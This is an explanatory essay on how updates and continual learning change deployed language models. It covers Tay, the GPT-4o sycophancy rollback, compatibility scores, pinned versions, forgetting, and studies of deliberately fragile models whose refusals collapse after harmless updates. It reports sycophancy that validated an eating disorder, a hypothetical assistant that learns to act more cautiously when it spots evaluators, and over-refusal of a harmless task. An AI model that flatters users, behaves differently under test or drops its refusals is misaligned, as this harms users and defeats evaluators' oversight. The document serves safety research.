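The NF-15B's pilots knew when the learning was on and had practised with it. People who use a chatbot often don't know that it has changed, and its maker can change it for all of them within days. Two well-known failures involved chatbots that were updated in nearly opposite ways. Microsoft's Tay learned from the public while in use, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o changed only when the company released a version it had tested.

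### Tay, a chatbot that learned from the public

*Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the conversation of a 19-year-old woman. According to *TayTweets with Trolls*, it used people's replies to refine its conversational model. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it.

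Microsoft's chatbot Tay was posting racist and sexist messages within hours of its launch, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised that Friday in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Microsoft's promise to bring Tay back only once the company could better anticipate malicious intent.

It is less clear how much of Tay's offensive output came from learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says that Tay began by parroting offensive messages and later generated its own, and quotes a spokesperson who blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". A chatbot with frozen weights that repeated text on request would have posted the same parroted messages, and the remedy would have been to limit its output.

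The messages that Tay composed itself are better evidence of learning, but even a chatbot that is not being updated can adopt an offensive tone from a conversation and lose it when the conversation ends. Regulators worry about learning that lets one group of users change what a chatbot writes to everyone else. The published accounts do not establish how often this happened with Tay, so Tay is probably weaker evidence against live learning than its reputation suggests.

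Tay shows how little time a maker may have to react when nobody checks what the public teaches a system. Restoring an earlier version would not have helped much, because it would have had the same users and been just as easily influenced by them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a pre-trained model, trains it on examples of good responses and then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o this way since May 2024.

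The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users and a new reward signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. The FDA's impact assessments for medical devices cover the combined effects of planned changes because of this kind of risk.

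OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning:

- The standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, generally looked good.
- The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares the results, people seemed to like it.
- Some of the expert testers who talked to the model said that it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

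None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Testers were uneasy about the update, but the test results were favourable, and the company chose to release it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of information OpenAI had just added to training. If a model learns to please people in a way that raises its ratings, the fault will look like an improvement in a test based on those ratings.

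The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A rating records how someone feels about one answer at the time, but bad advice may cause harm weeks later.

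The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days.

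OpenAI then changed its release rules. Behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good. The company added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It had not announced the April update, so it also promised to announce even subtle ones and describe their known limitations. Its release notes for 2026 do list smaller changes, such as a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant. The rule on testers' judgement is probably the most useful change because it covers faults that nobody has yet written a test for, but it works only if the company is willing to hold back a version that users seem to like.

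### What checked batches prevented

OpenAI had kept the previous version and knew when it had released the new one, so it could reverse the change while ChatGPT stayed in service, whereas Microsoft had to withdraw Tay altogether. The weights of OpenAI's model did not change further while its staff investigated.

Releasing updates in batches did not stop OpenAI's model from learning something harmful from its users. It may also have spread the fault faster than gradual learning would have, because everyone received the whole change within two days. Releasing the update to a small share of users for longer might have limited the harm further, if someone had been looking for the right problem. An approval test like the one Feng and colleagues designed would have let the update through if the test had used the same scores.

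Tay's users meant to corrupt it, whereas most people who rated ChatGPT's answers presumably did so in good faith. Defences against malicious users would not have helped in ChatGPT's case. The rollback also removed the update's improvements, such as its fresher data.

### An update that is better on average

An update can cause trouble even if it really does make a model more accurate. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people who had learned when to trust an adviser did worse after a more accurate one replaced it and failed in new places. To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned to rely on, the researchers defined a compatibility score:

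*C* = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. Ordinary training has no reason to aim for this, because it minimises a measure of error, *L*, that ignores the old version. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty:

*L*(total) = *L* + *λD*

where *D* equals *L* on the cases that the old version got right and zero on all others. An error on a case that the old version handled correctly therefore counts 1 + *λ* times as much as any other error. The developer chooses *λ*, and a value of zero gives ordinary training.

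An invented example has ten equally common kinds of case. The old version is right about kinds 1 to 6, and the developer has two possible replacements. For simplicity, each error counts as 1, although real training also depends on how confident the model was.

| Version | Kinds it gets right | Accuracy | Compatibility | Errors with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1 to 6 | 60% | | |
| A | 3 to 10 | 80% | 4/6 = 67% | 2 + 2*λ* |
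| B | 1 to 7 | 70% | 6/6 = 100% | 3 |

A has fewer errors, but both are new. Training would favour A if *λ* is below 0.5 and B if it is above.

Suppose a user has learned to accept the old version's advice on kinds 1 to 6 and works out the rest alone. As in the experiment, accepting correct advice earns four cents, accepting wrong advice costs sixteen and working alone earns nothing. With the old version, the user earns 24 cents from one case of each kind. If A replaces it and the user's habits stay the same, the user accepts four correct answers and two wrong ones, and loses 16 cents. If B replaces it instead, the user still earns 24 cents.

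Once the user has learned where the new version fails, A is worth 32 cents for every ten cases and B is worth 28. If this takes ten cases, A needs 60 cases in total to earn as much as the old version would have, and 110 to earn as much as B. If another disruptive update arrives after 50 cases, the user will not have recovered the loss from the first. A compatible update is therefore worth most to people who use a system rarely or whose system changes often.

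Bansal and colleagues retrained a simple model and a neural network on each of three subjects: criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. All six replacements ranked cases better than the originals. But without the penalty, the simple model of hospital deaths scored only 40% by this measure, and the other five scored 53% to 76%. The highest score came from the neural network on the same hospital data, so compatibility depends on the learning method as well as the subject.

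When the researchers added the penalty to the simple model's training, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance. Beyond a certain point, each further gain in compatibility reduced accuracy more. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated.

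Users differ in what they have learned to trust, so a developer could also fit the penalty to each user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) reports that this improved the trade-off by an average of 12.7% in one test, although some users gained only about 4%. But personalization gives users different versions, each of which needs its own tests.

### Answers lost between versions of a language model

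Updated language models also get some questions wrong that their older versions answered correctly. *MUSCLE* (2024) found such errors in every family of models it examined, and they were more common when the new version was only slightly better than the old one. To reduce them, it proposed an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to preserve the old version's correct answers. In one update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the adapter reduced the rate of these errors by about 40%.

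Such losses are hard to measure because a language model may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, therefore asked three OpenAI models 900 test questions, 50 times each. They called a question reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. As a check, they applied the same method to answers shuffled randomly between versions and found no reliable changes.

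| Update | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
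| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

After every update, the model did reliably better on some questions and reliably worse on others, whether its average score rose or fell. Such changes are probably less common in everyday use, because Xu and Wu avoided tests on which the models were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Even so, performance on more than half of the questions in each test barely changed.

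Some of the damage was to the format of the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 at following instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below when the marking allowed small differences in format. Such differences could break a program that expects an exact format, though a person reading the answers might hardly notice them.

Asking each question only once would have been a poor way to find these changes. Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each version and compared them. Across all nine comparisons, 175 answers changed from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were to questions that had become reliably worse. This method missed another 115 questions that had also become reliably worse.

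Some reports of silent changes are hard to interpret. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which the same version of Anthropic's Claude wrote database code that passed every check one day and code that failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change to its infrastructure, but ordinary variation between answers could have produced the same result. The differences it found between versions are harder to attribute to chance because there were several. For example, one version wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its output in unrequested extra data.

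If developers could tell which questions a model was likely to start getting wrong after an update, they could send only those to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in updates to small, openly available models. In one case, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the new one chose the howler monkey. The new model's confidence was the most useful sign for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text was more often useful.

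No sign worked best everywhere, and combining several rarely helped. Sheng and Lu still showed that sending risky questions back to the old model can work in principle, but a developer would have to keep both versions running. The comparisons also need access to a model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI do not usually provide.

### Fixed versions for developers

Software developers who build on a company's model can often choose whether to accept its updates. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) notes that OpenAI's model name "gpt-4o" may refer to a newer version after an update, while "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" always refers to the same one. The paper recommends the dated name, so that the developer's product changes only when the developer decides to change it.

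A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) studied a version of Claude whose weights and configuration, according to Anthropic's documentation, do not change. Yet one component of the bias it measured halved over time, while a related one stayed the same. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of the runs in June, but in all runs under the settings that later restored the earlier results. The study concludes that the systems a company uses to serve a model can alter its behaviour, as Thinking Machines Lab also found when server load changed a frozen model's answers.

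Fixed versions are also temporary. *AI Assurance* (2026) reports that providers retire them within 12 to 18 months of general release. OpenAI says it regularly retires older models and notifies affected customers. *Deprecation notice* reproduces a 2026 message in which OpenAI gave reliability and a simpler choice of models as its reasons. In *Clarification needed*, a developer whose product relies on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini asks what will remain after OpenAI shuts that version down on 10 December 2026. The developer can postpone the update and choose when to test for it, but cannot refuse it indefinitely.

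Updating a model may require considerable testing. *AI Assurance* points out that one question from a user can lead to several requests to a model, perhaps one to check that the question is safe, another to work out what the user wants and a third to format the answer. A new version may interpret any of these requests differently, so the developer has to test each one again.

Developers who delay an update also miss its improvements. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on Xu and Wu's mathematics questions and used about half as many tokens per question, so staying on the older model could mean paying more for less accurate answers.

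Skipping a version can reduce disruption. In mathematics, results changed reliably on 23% of questions from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 24% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but on only 15% from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, because some of the changes cancelled out. A developer who went straight from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol would have had fewer surprises than one who took both updates, but would have missed GPT-5.5, the best of the three at mathematics.

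### The argument for changing safeguards often

Predictability can also help attackers. They can study a fixed version of a chatbot for as long as it remains in use, and once one of them finds a weakness in its safeguards, others can keep exploiting it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology argued in June 2026 that companies should keep monitoring and updating their systems after release and stop treating security as a task they complete beforehand.

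NIST bases this on a proof by one of its scientists, Vassilev (2026), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. The proof concerns systems that accept text and use guardrails (rules and filters) to block requests their owners consider unacceptable. It assumes that the guardrails are finite and work by computation, and that the number of unacceptable requests is unlimited. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every true statement of mathematics. Vassilev adapts this reasoning to conclude that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every request designed to defeat it. A second theorem extends the conclusion to systems that limit request length. Neither theorem shows how to find a request that would succeed.

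The conclusion is plausible, but the proof supports it less directly than NIST implies. The proof identifies a mathematical statement, about some requests, that no checker can verify, and the step from there to a request that defeats a working filter is informal. A system that refused everything would let nothing harmful through, so any such limit can apply only to systems that remain useful, and the proof does not measure usefulness.

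The theorem does not imply that updating will eventually succeed either, because the updated guardrails are also finite. NIST's case for updating is economic. If a company keeps testing its own system for weaknesses and repairs them promptly, attackers have to keep finding new ones, which may cost more than they can afford. NIST also advises companies to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly, since some attacks will succeed. The economic argument does not depend on Gödel, and it is strongest where attackers are persistent and a successful attack would do great harm.

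Frequent changes to safeguards can surprise legitimate users, just as other updates can. *AI Assurance* warns that a newer model may apply safety rules more aggressively, and in *Test Before You Deploy* several versions of Claude returned empty results for a harmless data task because of security concerns. A company can update safeguards with fewer surprises by keeping the model fixed and changing only the guardrails around it. OpenAI did much the same in April 2025 when it changed ChatGPT's system prompt, a change that took effect sooner than the full rollback.

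*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple check for updates of this kind:

*D* = P(*g*(old) ≠ *g*(new))

Here *g* is the type of outcome that each version of the system chooses for a request, such as answering, declining or referring the user to a person. *D* is the share of requests for which the outcome changes. A high value is not necessarily bad, but the developer can inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, such as a nurse's question about overdoses that a new filter has started to block. The measure would probably have missed the fault in GPT-4o, because both versions answered the users and only the content of their answers differed.

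## Language models whose weights keep changing after release

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in batches, so each version kept the same weights until the next one replaced it. A language model's weights could instead keep changing while people use it, as it learns from their requests, corrections and reactions. Researchers call this continual learning, though the term also covers learning that leaves the weights fixed. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learning within one conversation, learning through a store of information that lasts between conversations, and learning through changes to the weights.

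Developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, so the evaluators' findings hold until the next version. Output filters and similar monitors also depend on the freeze because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, developers calibrate them on the version they release. According to the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many methods of training good behaviour, including reinforcement learning from feedback, also rely on a single, unchanging base model.

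### Current practice

According to Wilf-Townsend's *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updated itself through everyday use by December 2025. The nearest commercial example was Tab, a narrower model that the coding-assistant company Cursor was updating several times a day. In 2026, Pacchiardi and colleagues still described weight changes after release as "under research", while learning within conversations and through stored memories was already widely used.

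A provider may since have begun to update a released model's weights continually without saying so. Companies disclose little about how often they change their models. A laboratory could also let a model learn continually in internal use and release only frozen copies.

### The case for letting models learn

A frozen model goes out of date, repeats mistakes that its users have corrected, and gets no better with practice. A programmer who has fixed a hundred bugs in one company's software has a good idea where to look for the next, but a frozen model that has done the same work starts its next job with the same weights it had at the first. Notes can help, but the model has to reread them each time, and they have to fit in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once.

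Some researchers think that no amount of training before release can replace learning afterwards. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they base their case on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always an approximation and has to be updated continuously. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Their company depends on this being true, and the evidence from language models is so far less encouraging.

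The 2026 essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who asks what it would take for an AI to invent a new field, then further fields that build on it, without human help. He doubts that language models can do this at all. If they can, he expects them to need changing weights, because a model could not fit centuries of new ideas into its context window if its training contained nothing like them.

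For more ordinary work, freezing a model may sacrifice less usefulness than these arguments suggest, because a frozen model misses only what an available method would have let it learn. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems improve with experience in six fields, including software engineering, database queries and forecasts of disease outbreaks. In its tests, leaving earlier material in the model's context worked better than mechanisms designed for continual learning.

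### What three small models forgot

In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion parameters or fewer on one task at a time, as might happen if a model on someone's laptop adapted to its owner's changing work. The tasks were to judge whether a central bank's statement favoured higher or lower interest rates, to answer school science questions, and to solve arithmetic problems, with 500 training examples for each. They froze the original weights and trained a small adapter, which carried over from one task to the next.

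The table shows average accuracy on all three tasks. The starting figures follow from the gains that the study reports.

| Model | At the start | After bank statements | After science | After arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 52.2% | 43.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 53.7% | 57.8% | 48.5% |

Gemma clearly showed catastrophic forgetting. Its accuracy on bank statements rose from 22% to 55% with training, then fell to 31% when it trained on science. Qwen forgot nothing on average, and later training slightly improved its results on earlier tasks. Gemma and Qwen differed even though all three models had the same lessons and settings, so a developer could not have predicted one model's behaviour from another's.

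Training on arithmetic made all three models worse at it. Llama's accuracy fell from 44% to 24%. The training examples gave only the final number, so the models may have learned to do the same, without working through the problem.

The order of the tasks mattered too. When arithmetic came first and bank statements last, Gemma finished at 40.7% instead of 32.0%, while Qwen finished slightly lower than it had with the earlier order. Two copies of a model could therefore end up different if they learned the same things from two users in different orders.

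The study used none of the usual protections against forgetting. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists three: penalising changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, mixing old examples with new ones, and adding new capacity for each task. These methods usually rely on the system being told when one task ends and another begins. Chatbot users don't say when they switch tasks, so the methods work less well or need a way to detect the change.

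Paula and colleagues tested only small models, and did not test whether the models still refused harmful requests. Much larger models may forget less, but the results make it hard to regard forgetting as solved.

### Correct feedback that made predictions worse

In *LARC*, Zou and Donz (2026) tested learning from feedback during use. They added 12,288 adjustable numbers to a frozen model of about a billion parameters. These numbers changed whenever feedback arrived, and a reset returned them to their trained starting values.

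In the first experiment, the model had to pick the right computer program from four candidates. It received each candidate's failure count on four examples and updated itself twice. Its expected error on new examples fell from 54.0% to 29.3% with one set of starting values and from 61.3% to 24.6% with another. The feedback clearly helped, but simply choosing the candidate with the fewest failures gave an error of only 0.8%.

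In the second, longer experiment, the model predicted how 3,321 automated jobs in two software projects, NumPy and pandas, would end. The jobs came in chronological order, and the model received each result only after the job had finished. Zou and Donz scored the predictions from 0 for perfect to 1 for completely confident and wrong. The model averaged 0.181 when it kept its updates and 0.127 when it was reset to its starting values for every prediction. A mixture of four simple forecasting methods did better than either, averaging 0.102.

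The labels were not the problem. When the researchers shuffled them, the score worsened to 0.331, so the model was learning something real from the correct ones. The results for pandas show where it went wrong:

| Outcome | Jobs | Average loss with resets | Average loss with updates kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,310 | 0.040 | 0.205 |
| Failure | 32 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Cancelled | 704 | 0.848 | 0.699 |
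| Other | 192 | 0.269 | 0.733 |

The updates improved predictions for failed or cancelled jobs but made them much worse for successful jobs, which were far more common. Zou and Donz suggest this is because the jobs finishing at any moment can differ from those just starting, so an update may fit recent results but make the next predictions worse. Smaller update steps did not reliably help.

The main score gives half its weight to one group of NumPy jobs, but the result is similar if every job counts equally (0.233 with resets and 0.341 without). Dasari's online learner outperformed frozen models, but it received each answer immediately, whereas Zou and Donz's model received answers after a delay, as most deployed systems would.

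### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also change how a model behaves in situations unrelated to the training data. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, could make a model behave badly in general even if the bad examples were all of one kind. In their best-known case, a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code gave harmful answers to questions that weren't about programming. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

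*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) reviews later studies in which training on harmless examples weakened a model's refusals. In one study the examples were unusual, and in another ten were enough when the model overfit to them. Training on related material could also bring back information that developers had removed from a model.

These were deliberate experiments, and some used extreme settings. Ordinary use might still produce similar conditions if a model learned separately from each user, because one person's requests can be narrow and repetitive. An assistant that processed one company's invoices for months would have little variety in its training data.

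### Passing every test before an update

Bakman and colleagues prove that safety tests of a model's answers, however many it passes, cannot guarantee that the model will stay safe after a small, harmless update.

They begin with a set *O* of forbidden pairs, each consisting of a request *x* and an answer *y* that the model should never give to it. A model *f* passes if

*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* for every pair (*x*, *y*) in *O*

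The model is robust to an update if it still passes after one training step of any size on the new data. The first theorem states that passing does not imply robustness, and that no black-box evaluation, which examines only a model's inputs and outputs, can establish robustness, even with unlimited questions. The theorem applies to any set of forbidden answers and any update data, including data unrelated to those answers.

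Models with very different weights can give identical answers, but the same training step can change them differently because its effect depends on the weights. Zou and Donz give a small example in which a model's output depends only on the product of two numbers, *a* and *b*. One copy has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and another has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. Both products are zero, so the copies answer every question identically. Yet the same training step moves the product four times as far in the second copy as in the first.

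A large network has many spare parameters, which allow much greater differences. The second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a single update could release may grow in proportion to this spare capacity.

The theorems assume mild mathematical conditions and a network with more capacity than it needs. They show that fragile models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The definition of robustness is also demanding, since a long enough step can damage almost any model. One of the ordinary models in the experiments broke down at the largest step size tested.

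For the experiments, the researchers deliberately made fragile versions of two openly available models, then gave both the ordinary and the fragile versions a single update on 32 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests from one standard test that each version handled safely:

| | Ordinary Llama | Fragile Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Fragile Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 97.5% | 95.4% | 85.2% | 94.8% |
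| After general instructions | 97.3% | 8.5% | 80.9% | 4.4% |
| After a different collection of instructions | 98.7% | 22.3% | 78.8% | 8.0% |
| After mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% | 78.6% | 85.3% |

Before the update, the fragile version of Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one, so an evaluator who compared only their scores on this test would have wrongly chosen it. The same method produced models that became dishonest or revealed information they had seemed to forget. For example, the fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6%.

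Whether a model failed depended on the update. Updating on mathematics problems, which differed most from the data used to make the fragile models, had little effect. With the smallest step size, the researchers could not produce a model that first passed the tests and then failed.

Bakman and colleagues call it an open question whether such extreme fragility arises in normal training. They think milder forms might occur naturally, perhaps after many harmless updates. The ordinary Llama's stability is somewhat reassuring, but it was shown for only a single step.

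The theorem is a strong argument against relying on tests from before an update, but evaluators can still test the model afterwards. A company that retrains a model, freezes it and tests the new version has direct evidence about the version it will release. A model that changes after every conversation never stays the same long enough to be tested this way. According to a shorter account by Bakman and colleagues, an evaluator would have to examine the weights, the rule that updates them, or the model's behaviour after updates.

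### Who controls what a model learns

A company training a model before release chooses the data, so it can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that a model that keeps learning in use could do most of its learning on data that nobody has selected in this way. In effect, it would go through another stage of training whose goal is to do well at whatever job it has.

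Jobs can reward the wrong things. People who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time, and people who are paid for attention may gradually do more of whatever attracts it. The essay describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI use. Such a system could keep improving at its job while getting worse in other respects.

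The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes how a coding assistant's safety evaluation might become outdated within six months without any attack. The assistant could learn about software vulnerabilities from security researchers with legitimate questions, so an earlier finding that it had limited hacking ability would no longer be true. It might also learn to recognise the formal style of evaluators' questions and respond to them more cautiously.

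A model that keeps learning after release could also become less likely to refuse harmful requests. Suppose 95 of every 100 users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request. A model that learns from user satisfaction will tend to give way whenever someone objects, so the other five will get the same help. More frequent tests might not solve the problem, because the model could learn from the tests too.

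These scenarios are hypothetical, as no major provider's model has yet learned this way. The closest real case is GPT-4o, which changed only in batches but probably became more sycophantic partly because of users' ratings.

Continual learning would also weaken the safeguard of removing dangerous material from a model's training data, because a user could later supply that material in small pieces. A company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset before training begins, but a model that learns from conversations would receive the same material one message at a time, which makes a harmful pattern harder to spot.

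Regulators would face similar difficulties. Wilf-Townsend notes that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 have rules that apply only to certain models, such as those trained with a given amount of computing power. If models gain abilities in use, their original training becomes a poorer guide to which ones need oversight. There might eventually be at least as many different models as users.

### Limits on drift

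One compromise is to let a model learn but limit how far it can move from the version that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a drift bound, with a new evaluation whenever a model exceeds it. Drift here means change in the model, whereas earlier it meant change in the data.

The difficulty is to find a measure of distance that corresponds to harm. Paula and colleagues tried one on their three small models. They gave each model a fixed set of questions and compared the probabilities for the first token of its answer before and after training. The measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

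*D* = Σ *p*(new) log(*p*(new)/*p*(old))

where the sum covers every possible token. It is zero if the probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The researchers averaged it over all the questions.

Across 18 trained versions, those that drifted more were generally less accurate (correlation −0.68). But the correlation was −0.85 with the tasks in one order and −0.29 with the order reversed, and the weaker correlation could easily be due to chance.

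Their figures can be used to estimate roughly what a limit on drift would have done in the original order. With a limit of 3, a developer would have rejected the arithmetic training in Qwen and Llama, which lowered both models' average accuracy. The developer would also have rejected Gemma's first update, which took its drift to 3.02 but raised its accuracy from 40% to 52%. A limit of 4 would have allowed that improvement and blocked Gemma's arithmetic training, but it would also have let Llama's accuracy fall by nine percentage points. Even a limit chosen after seeing the results would not have separated all the good updates from the bad ones.

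Part of the problem may be that a new answer format can change the first token completely without making the answer worse. A better set of questions, or a measure based on whole answers, might help. But any limit based only on answers has the weakness Bakman and colleagues identified: a model may show no drift and still be prone to change sharply at its next update.

### Separate parts and records of updates

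Developers could also keep some parts of a model fixed and let others learn. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests putting safety behaviour in the stable part, but acknowledges that current models aren't divided this way. In current models, the same weights support both skills and refusals.

An adapter provides a simpler separation because it leaves all the original weights unchanged, but it does not confine the effects of learning. In Paula and colleagues' study, Gemma's answers changed a great deal even though its original weights never did. Zou and Donz explain that a small adjustable part can have a large effect because limiting how many numbers may change does not limit how large they become, and the rest of the model processes their output.

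Removing the adapter restores the tested model exactly. In the experiment with software jobs, this reset was better than keeping what the model had learned. But resetting a useful assistant would erase everything it had learned, good and bad. Keeping the changeable part small may also reduce hidden risks. Bakman and colleagues trained adapters to reveal random sequences only after an update, and the number of sequences an adapter could hide grew roughly in proportion to its size.

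*Macaron-V1* (2026) adds a check before anything reaches the adapters. The system first searches for better instructions, skills and ways of using tools, without changing any weights. It then selects records of successful work for training. Each record must satisfy an evaluator, clearly belong to the intended task and contain enough information to be worth learning from. This filter may keep out duplicates and lucky successes, but a user's correction has to wait for the next round of training.

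Logs of updates would help investigators find out how a model had changed. In an example from Wilf-Townsend, a developer takes care to prevent a model from discriminating by race. Another company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent then unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. A log could show at which stage the discrimination began, though a court would still have to decide who was responsible.

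A log of conversations shows what a model was exposed to, which may differ from what it learned. Zou and Donz's example of two identical-looking copies illustrates why a record of a model's answers would not be enough to reproduce its later development. Developers have to save its exact weights and any feedback that has not yet reached it. If each user has a separate copy, these records could reveal a lot about that user.

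### Testing how a model develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues think evaluators should study how a model changes as it learns. Before release, they would run copies of the model through long simulations of use, some with ordinary users and some with people trying to corrupt it, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy. They would then use these records to train a monitor that predicts how a model in real use is likely to change, and how uncertain that prediction is.

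An older proposal, *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022), recommends testing models frequently as they learn, especially where safety is at stake, because sparse tests can miss harmful changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot run a full test after every step when a general-purpose model learns separately from each user. Forecasts would let evaluators focus on the copies most likely to go wrong.

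One obstacle to predicting how a model will change after release is that small differences can grow, as they do in weather forecasting. If each session multiplies the difference between two copies of a model by 1.1, the difference is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 sessions, so a tiny error in measuring the starting point would ruin the forecast.

The other obstacle is that models may settle into several patterns of behaviour, and the simulations may never reach some of them. If 1% of users would lead a model into a harmful pattern, 100 independent simulations would have a 37% chance of missing it. Among a million users, about 10,000 would lead a model into it. Attackers would make both problems worse by looking for paths that evaluators had missed.

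Developers could design models that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest checks on each update, an automatic pause or rollback when learning goes wrong, and contractive update rules, which bring similar copies closer together over time. If each session multiplied the difference between two copies by 0.9 instead of 1.1, the difference would almost vanish after 100 sessions. But the effect of a valuable lesson from the first session would fade just as fast. Leakage in an aircraft's controller has the same drawback.

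Nobody has yet shown how well such forecasts work for a large model whose weights change during use. Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to start with current systems, which learn within conversations and through stored information, and to measure how serious the obstacles are.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes examining the model's internal mechanisms. If researchers knew which ones produced refusals, they could check that those were still there after each batch of updates. This might reveal damage before it affected any answers, and wouldn't depend on guessing the right test questions. However, existing methods mostly describe a fixed model and are not ready to track one that keeps changing.

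Companies could avoid many of these problems by letting a model learn continually in-house and regularly releasing frozen copies. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible, with releases only as frequent as thorough testing allows. The public would later get much of the benefit of continual learning, but the company's staff would still work with a model that nobody had fully tested.

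### Possible safety benefits

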